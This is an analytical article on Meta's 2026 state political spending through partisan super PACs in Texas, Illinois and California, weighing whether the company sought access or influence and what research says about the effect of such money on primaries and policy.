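All seventeen candidates that Meta's committees are known to have backed belonged to the party that controlled their state at the time. Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers in Texas, and Democrats held all three in Illinois and California. The national split between the parties therefore depends on which states Meta entered and how much it spent in each.

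The choice of states may have depended instead on where AI or data center bills were pending, as Anastasakos suggests. Illinois was one. *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, the brief item for investors, lists three proposals there: taxes on social media, a two-year halt to data center incentives, and limits on the algorithms that platforms use for minors. Texas and Illinois also hold their primaries early in the year, which made them natural places to start. Meta may have picked states by their bills and primary dates, then supported whichever party could pass or stop the bills.

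California fits the pattern set by Texas and Illinois, but one party controls each of these states. If Meta supports whichever party is in power, it should support both where one holds the governorship and the other the legislature, or where each holds one chamber. The committees have no known campaigns outside these three states, so this prediction hasn't been tested.

Leading the Future, the larger AI network, provides a rough comparison. The state legislators it endorsed in May were all Republicans, even in Michigan and Pennsylvania, where each party held one chamber and a donor that only wanted to back whoever held power would have had reason to endorse Democrats too. An AI committee can therefore favor one party in a divided state, but these endorsements don't show that Meta did.

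### Meta's federal PAC

Meta has a longer record of giving in federal politics, where its employee-funded PAC gives directly to candidates. The contributions.fyi page *Meta Platforms, Inc*, compiled from federal records, shows $663,200 in contributions from the PAC to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026. Republicans received 52%, Democrats received 46%, and the rest went to two independents.

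The total was split evenly between the parties, but Democrats received 54% of the money for House members and Republicans received 60% of the money for senators. Four of the seven largest recipients were California House Democrats, led by Pete Aguilar with $15,000. This fits one of the PAC's stated criteria, the extent of Meta's presence in a candidate's state or district.

The page counts only gifts to people who are still in Congress, so the full split, including gifts to members who have since retired or lost, may be different. The figures also cover almost six years, in which control of both chambers changed, so they can't show whether the PAC gave more to a party once it won a majority.

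Meta's federal record is closer to the equal funding of its Republican and Democratic arms than to their unequal spending. Meta lists "political balance" among the factors its federal PAC considers, but for the state committees it mentions only candidates' agreement with its policy priorities. Meta may therefore have funded the two arms equally out of habit from its federal giving, without making balance a rule in the states.

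The Republican arm spent about twice as much in one quarter as the PAC gave to all 148 members in nearly six years. A typical member received between $2,000 and $7,000 from the PAC, enough to help with a fundraising target but too little to decide a race. Nearly half a million dollars for one candidate might decide a primary.

### Research on why companies give to both parties

Political scientists have two main explanations for how donors choose candidates, and both can apply to the same company. Some donors want access, meaning a hearing from whoever holds office, so they give to likely winners without much regard to party. Donors can also try to change who holds office by giving to candidates who already agree with them, in races where the money might affect the result.

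In *The Financial Incumbency Advantage* (2014), Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall tested how much donors value officeholders. They studied very close elections for the US House and state legislatures, where luck largely determines which party wins. They compared donations at the next election in districts a party had barely won with those in districts it had barely lost, because ordinary incumbents may be better candidates than their challengers in the first place. Holding the seat increased a party's share of donations by about 20 to 25 percentage points. Most of the effect came from interest groups that seek access, and it was especially strong among donors from heavily regulated industries.

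Control of a whole chamber has a similar value. In *How Much Is Majority Status in the U.S. Congress Worth?* (1999), Gary Cox and Eric Magar studied changes of party control, including the Republican takeover of 1994, and estimated that being in the House majority was worth about $36,000 per member in contributions from corporate and trade association PACs, after accounting for factors such as committee seats and voting records. Many business donors evidently cared about who ran the chamber as well as what individual members believed.

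Neither study shows that donors got the access they wanted. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested that directly in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices were told that the visitors were donors and which were told only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff took part in 12.5% of cases when the office was told about the donations, and in 2.4% when it was not. When other senior staff are included, visitors identified as donors got such meetings three to four times as often.

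Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that the word "donor" helped visitors get meetings. But the visitors were individuals who had given to campaigns, while Meta's committees buy their own advertising. A legislator may be less grateful for a mailing he didn't request than for a contribution to his campaign. Meta also has other ways to get a meeting. It spent $20.4 million on federal lobbying between 2021 and 2026, about 31 times what its PAC gave to current members, according to contributions.fyi.

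### Which explanation fits Meta

A company seeking access to officeholders can be expected to give modest sums to many of them, favor the party in power, and avoid fights with incumbents. Meta's federal PAC gives this way. Meta's Republican super PAC did the same in the Texas House, where it backed eight sitting members and spent an average of about $27,000 on each.

A company trying to change who governs should concentrate its money on fewer races, particularly those without an incumbent. The committees' spending fits this pattern more closely. They are known to have spent about $3.07 million on candidates in the three states. Sitting legislators received about 12% of it, if Making Our Tomorrow divided its Illinois money evenly. Counting Hancock, who held his office by appointment, as an incumbent raises the share to 28%. Most of the rest went to races for open seats.

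Spending on open seats can also be a way to gain access, because it lets a company back a future officeholder early. Polls favored Becerra, Hancock had the governor's endorsement, and Meta's three Texas Senate candidates won their primaries easily. Most of these candidates were reasonable choices for a company that wanted to be on good terms with the eventual winner.

California Leads made the clearest attempt to change who governs. In Assembly District 67, it backed Mark Pulido over Ada Briceño, a fellow Democrat who, according to Wolffe, had endorsements from the California Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. A company that wanted only good relations with the ruling party would have had little reason to spend more than $1.25 million against the party's preferred candidate. Google shared in that decision, so the spending is weaker evidence about Meta than a payment from one of Meta's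 own committees would be.

Seeking access to lawmakers therefore explains Meta's Republican spending fairly well. Its Democratic spending, at least when California Leads is included, looks more like an attempt to decide which Democrats hold power. That difference would make sense if Meta expected more trouble from progressive Democrats than from most Texas Republicans. In California, it could oppose progressive Democrats and still support the governing party.

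Meta's super PACs differ from the best-known model for industry super PACs, the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. According to Sledge, Fairshake built up a large fund to punish candidates who favored regulation and reward allies in both parties. Meta's super PACs also rewarded allies, but their known campaigns in Texas and Illinois supported candidates rather than attacking them. A legislator who voted against Meta could lose its help without necessarily facing an attack.

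The Democratic takeover of the Texas House provides a better test of Meta's motives than anything in the 2026 records. If Meta mainly wants access, it will probably start supporting Texas Democrats, especially those who lead committees on energy and technology. If it mainly wants friendlier legislators, it could instead help Republicans win back the seats they lost or support business-friendly candidates in Democratic primaries.

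*Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) reported in October that Joel Kaplan, the company's Republican policy chief, was leaving just before expected Democratic gains in Washington. A company concerned with access might well want someone else in that job under a Democratic Congress. But the timing alone does not show why Kaplan left, and it is not direct evidence about the state committees.

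### Does supporting both parties take away voters' choice?

Critics object that a company with allies in both parties can get its way whoever wins. Voters who want stricter AI laws may then find that changing the party in power makes no difference. Reed Showalter, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Illinois, made a broader complaint when Meta's separate super PACs for each party became known. "We can't afford more corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech," he wrote, according to Common Dreams.

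Meta says it chooses candidates for their views on technology, and that these views do not follow party lines. The second claim is sound, since politicians in both parties have called for AI laws and for conditions on data centers. A company that supported only one party would have ignored possible allies and opponents in the other.

Voters could still choose candidates Meta had not supported. Meta's committees are not known to have backed opposing candidates in the same race. In each of three Texas House districts, voters replaced a Republican Meta had supported with a Democrat it had not. In Illinois, Democratic primary voters rejected three of the four candidates Meta had supported.

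The argument that Meta's spending limits voters' choice is stronger in places where one party always wins, because the primary effectively decides the election. A company that backs Republicans in East Texas and Democrats in Chicago can try to influence the deciding vote in both places. If its candidate wins that primary, Meta can limit the choice in November without supporting both sides of the race.

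Party labels are also less useful to voters on AI, because the issue does not divide the parties neatly. Someone who cares about taxes or abortion can learn a good deal from a candidate's party, but someone who cares about data centers or AI safety rules learns little from it and has to find out what each candidate thinks.

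## What the results and earlier studies say about the effect of the money

Twelve of the sixteen candidates whom Meta's party arms backed in March won their primaries. That 75% success rate doesn't measure the effect of the money, because many of the twelve would have won without it. Measuring the effect would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without Meta's spending.

### How a committee gets a high success rate

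After the November election, a spokesman for the cryptocurrency network Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 federal races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which the network spends fairly small sums on candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards its friends and raises its success rate.

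Meta's preference for incumbents improves its record in the same way, whether or not the company intended it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had also endorsed two of Meta's candidates, Brett Ligon and David Cook, for open Senate seats, so their victories could count as successes for him as easily as for Meta.

Meta spent less than $38,000 on any one House member in the Texas primaries, and other groups spent far more. Texans for Lawsuit Reform, a Republican group that wants to make it harder to sue businesses, spent $424,000 defending one incumbent, Angelia Orr, and a casino company's committee added $146,000. Even much larger sums often failed in races for open seats. Armin Mizani, the mayor of Keller, was on course to win an open seat although Texans for Lawsuit Reform had spent millions against him.

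### Eight Texas incumbents and the base rate

All eight Texas House members Meta supported won renomination. The table compares them with every Republican who sought another term in the same chamber on the same day, using the March 19 count in Ballotpedia's *Incumbents defeated in state legislative elections, 2026*.

| Republican members of the Texas House | Ran | Lost the primary | Success rate |
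|---|---|---|---|
| All who sought renomination | 74 | 2 | 97.3% |
| Those with a primary opponent | 29 | 2 | 93.1% |
| Those Meta backed | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Eight names drawn at random from the 74 would have had a 79% chance of all being winners. Some of Meta's eight may have had no opponent and so could not have lost. If all eight had opponents, the fairer comparison is with the 29 contested members, and the chance falls to 52%. A perfect record was therefore at least as likely as not without any help from Meta.

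By the same calculation, eight typical members in contested races would have lost about half a seat between them, on average. Meta's money could have saved more than that only if it went to members in unusual danger, and the small sums Meta spent on each suggest that it did not.

Few Texas incumbents lost renomination in 2026, so the same record would have meant more in 2024, when 15 of the 83 Republicans seeking renomination to the legislature lost. Eight of those 83 chosen at random would all have survived only about 19% of the time.

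### What experiments show about mail and advertising

Field experiments avoid the problem of donors backing likely winners. A campaign contacts a random group of voters and leaves a similar group alone, so any difference in how the groups vote, beyond chance, comes from the contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing studies, most of them experiments of this kind, with nine of their own.

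The researchers themselves studied door-to-door canvassing by Working America, a group affiliated with the labor movement, in 2015 and 2016. Voters first took an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them with either a message about the candidates or an unrelated one, and voters said in a later survey how they meant to vote. Because both groups were visited, the researchers could compare people who had all answered the door.

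The best estimate was that contact from a campaign in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic reading of the studies was one in 175. The researchers found that contact many months earlier moved voters by about three percentage points, excluding one unusual study, but the effect had faded in both studies that checked again later.

Kalla and Broockman did find clear effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. They argue that in November most voters choose by party label, and little else can change their minds. Voters can't do this in a primary, because all the candidates belong to the same party.

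Meta's mail, calls and digital ads in Texas therefore reached voters in the kind of election where persuasion is possible. The evidence is thinner for digital ads than for mail, calls and canvassing. The experiments also measure the effect of one more contact rather than of a whole campaign, as the two researchers pointed out in an article for Good Authority, a political science website.

The margins better show whether persuasion could have changed a result. Trent Ashby beat Rhonda Ward by 28,403 votes out of about 115,000. To decide that race, Meta's money would have had to move at least 14,202 voters from Ward to Ashby, or about one voter in eight. That is four times the three-point effect of early contact in the general election studies, even if the campaign reached everyone who voted. Money is most likely to decide a close race, and the races of Ligon, Cook, Paul Kendrick and Adam Braun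 were not close either.

Mail and calls can also bring supporters to the polls, which might matter more when few people vote. In the same article, Kalla and Broockman estimated that conventional turnout efforts raised turnout by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Methods based on psychological research, such as social pressure, raised it by about two points. Neither increase would have changed the outcome of Meta's three Senate primaries in Texas.

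### What changed in the states after 2010

A second line of research looks at elections as a whole. Before *Citizens United*, nearly half the states banned corporations from spending independently on state elections. The ruling ended those bans and had little effect on the law in the other states, so researchers can compare how elections in the two groups changed.

Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, found that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house race by about 4 percentage points overall, and by 10 or more in several states. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems hard to reconcile with one persuaded voter in 800. Ending a ban may affect who runs, how many supporters vote and what the news covers, in addition to any effect mailings have on the people who open them. When a race is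 close, a small change in votes can also produce a much larger change in the chance of winning.

In this comparison, a Republican swing that happened to be stronger in the states with bans would look like an effect of the ruling. The result is also of little use for judging Meta's primaries, where both candidates belonged to the same party. It applies better to the November elections, but Meta is not known to have spent money on its Texas candidates after March.

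Newer research covers the ruling's effect on laws as well as seats. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank that campaigns against corporate money in politics, summarizes studies that use the same comparison. Outside spending grew about twice as much in the states that lost their bans as elsewhere. Legislators there cut corporate tax rates by 4 to 8 percent and passed laws that favor businesses in lawsuits, while policy on unrelated matters such as gun control did not change. This strengthens the case that the ruling caused the changes, because a general shift to the right would probably have affected gun laws too. Still, this is an advocate's summary, and it describes what happened when all companies gained the right to spend, which is a much bigger change than one company backing seventeen candidates in three states.

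### AI committees in federal races

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 US House and Senate seats in 2026, or about $1.16 million a seat, according to Stan. That total includes networks that want light regulation and networks that want more. Meta's committees are known to have spent about $180,000 per candidate, mostly in much smaller districts.

The table keeps the federal and state results apart. Two of the federal rows combine AI and cryptocurrency money, because White counts them together.

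| Level | Who spent | Races | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Leading the Future | Republican House primaries in Texas and North Carolina, March 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Federal | Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm | Illinois House primaries of Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. | 1 of 2 |
| Federal | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | Primaries for 88 seats | 80 of 88 |
| Federal | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | Competitive general election races called by the morning of November 4 | 3 of 12 |
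| State | Forge the Future Project | Texas Republican primaries | 11 of 12 |
| State | Making Our Tomorrow | Illinois Democratic primaries | 1 of 4 |

The first row comes from Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), which reports that Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of the three winners. All three ran in strongly Republican districts. The primary total comes from White's *Election results*, and the general election count comes from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

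Leading the Future's results in March were similar to Meta's, with both groups doing well in Republican primaries in Texas and having more trouble in Democratic primaries around Chicago. Leading the Future backed candidates for Congress, while Meta backed candidates for state office, so Meta's name alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. Local circumstances explain some of it. Weigel (2026), in *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois*, thought that voters had not forgiven Jackson for a 2013 campaign finance conviction, and that Bean won partly because several candidates to her left split the vote.

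The federal committees did much worse in November. The AI industry's largest expenditure on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Meta's committees are not known to have spent heavily on a close race between a Republican and a Democrat, so their high success rate in Texas isn't evidence that they did better than the federal committees.

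### Where the money was large enough to matter

The best evidence that spending affected a state race comes from California, but most of the money there came from donors other than Meta. Ada Briceño told Wolffe that she lost the primary in Assembly District 67 "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". Her own polling had shown her well ahead of Mark Pulido, the nearest Democrat, before interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him between April 9 and the June 2 primary. Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000, and two card rooms spent $500,000 supporting Briceño.

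The losing candidate's account fits the research, although she has reason to blame the money and a campaign's private poll is not strong evidence. Voters could not use party labels to choose between the two Democrats, and the spending was about fifteen times what Pulido's own campaign could afford. Meta took part through California Leads, which supplied only a minority of the total.

Wolffe reports that at least nine Democrats with business backing won legislative seats in November, after technology companies and investors had spent at least $50 million. Political analysts told KQED that the technology committees won mostly by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts (*Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*). The party would have held those seats anyway, but the money may have affected which Democrats won them.

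### The votes on data centers

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data centers. The data center side lost all but one, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the results to worries about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction.

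These votes are better evidence of opinion on data centers than any candidate's result, because they decided nothing else. But they do not represent the whole country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where residents are already angry. The 40 results don't show how a town without a dispute would have voted.

They also don't show how voters treat a candidate backed by an AI company. A person can vote against a data center and still vote for a legislator Meta supports, particularly if the ads are about taxes. In California, Democrats backed by technology money won on the same night.

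### Did Meta's support backfire?

*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, a November opinion article in the left-wing magazine In These Times, argues that taking technology money lost candidates votes. Two organizers from Make the Road Action, a campaign group that had canvassed against the industry, wrote the article. Most of the losers it mentions are Republicans, who were losing across the country that night for many reasons. A better example is Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman friendly to the industry, who lost to a more progressive candidate. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain that result, but it was a federal race and Meta's committees had no known part in it.

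Three of the eight Texas House Republicans Meta supported lost in November, but their losses can be explained without supposing that Meta's support hurt them. Democrats were on course to gain 21 of the 88 seats they did not already hold, about 24%. Eight Republican seats drawn at random would have included three or more losses about 29% of the time. The three members were also in districts that Democrats had targeted.

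Jaime Andrade's defeat in Illinois is harder to dismiss. Ballotpedia counted 72 Democratic members of the Illinois House who sought renomination and only one who lost, presumably Andrade. He was also the only one of the 72 Meta is known to have backed. But a committee may spend on an incumbent because he is already in trouble, and a sports-betting committee was helping him too. The progressive group that celebrated his defeat blamed a different AI committee, so Meta's involvement was probably not central to the campaign against him.

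Opponents have tried to use the industry's support against candidates, as Demi Palecek did against Braun. In Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco, Jackie Elward made outside money a main theme of her campaign after a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million on her Democratic opponent. KQED reports that she won. This is the clearest case of the argument working in a state race, but the money was not Meta's, and labor unions also supported Elward.

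*The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, found advertisements about the industry in 136 races for Congress or governor, using search terms broad enough to include "surveillance" and "online safety". One advertisement attacked a Republican in North Carolina over support from AI super PACs. Another attacked Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for supporting tax breaks for Meta, and Ricketts won anyway. The group argues that campaigns would not pay for such messages unless their polling showed that the messages worked. The advertisements are reasonable evidence of what consultants believed, but not of votes changed.

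National polling shows the same gap. In a *Wall Street Journal* poll cited by the In These Times article, 56% of voters called data centers a key issue in their choice for Congress, but concern about data centers is not the same as a reaction to a candidate's donors. In March, during Meta's known campaigns in Texas and Illinois, many voters may not have had a firm view of either. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, said then that AI and cryptocurrency companies were "so new to the game that public opinion isn't very well formed about them" (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

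In Montana, the backlash was against corporate money in general. More than 65% of voters there approved a ban on corporations giving to campaigns or funding political committees in the state, according to *Voters Lead a Backlash Against the Oligarchy* (Baratta and Wimbish, 2026). A company that breaks the ban can lose the right to do business in Montana. If other states copied the ban and courts upheld it, committees like Meta's could not operate in those states.

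### Influence on legislators who fear becoming a target

A committee can change policy without changing who wins an election. A legislator who has seen a committee attack a colleague may drop or soften a bill, and election results would not show that. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of being attacked. Fairshake took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. The industry spent $64 million in 2026 to keep him from returning, but he won, and White thinks his win has weakened the threat.

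For state legislators, the nearest warning is the defeat of Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who lost a congressional primary after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The lesson is mixed, because the opposing network spent about $15 million for Bores, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Meta has given legislators less reason to be afraid, since its partisan super PACs are not known to have attacked anyone. The defeat of Briceño, who had called for AI regulation, makes the threat of such attacks more credible in California, although Grow California, not a Meta committee, paid for the ones on her. Other legislators may respond to the size of Meta's budget rather than its record. If so, the return of $25 million in the summer reduced the threat.

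Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune in the spring that AI money "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". That is a forecast, and the direct evidence for the states is even weaker. Spending reports list candidates and payments, not bills, and Meta's stated aims don't mention any particular vote. The investor brief about the Illinois social media tax is a secondhand account, and the link it describes is based on timing.

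It is too early to look for an effect on regular legislation in Texas. The Texas Tribune reports that members began filing bills for the 2027 session only after the November election. The legislature's votes on data centers could provide a fairer test than the election did. The votes of the five Meta-backed House members who kept their seats can be compared with those of other Republicans from similar districts, and with their own earlier votes. A difference between the two groups might not be due to the money, because Meta says it chose candidates who already agreed with it.
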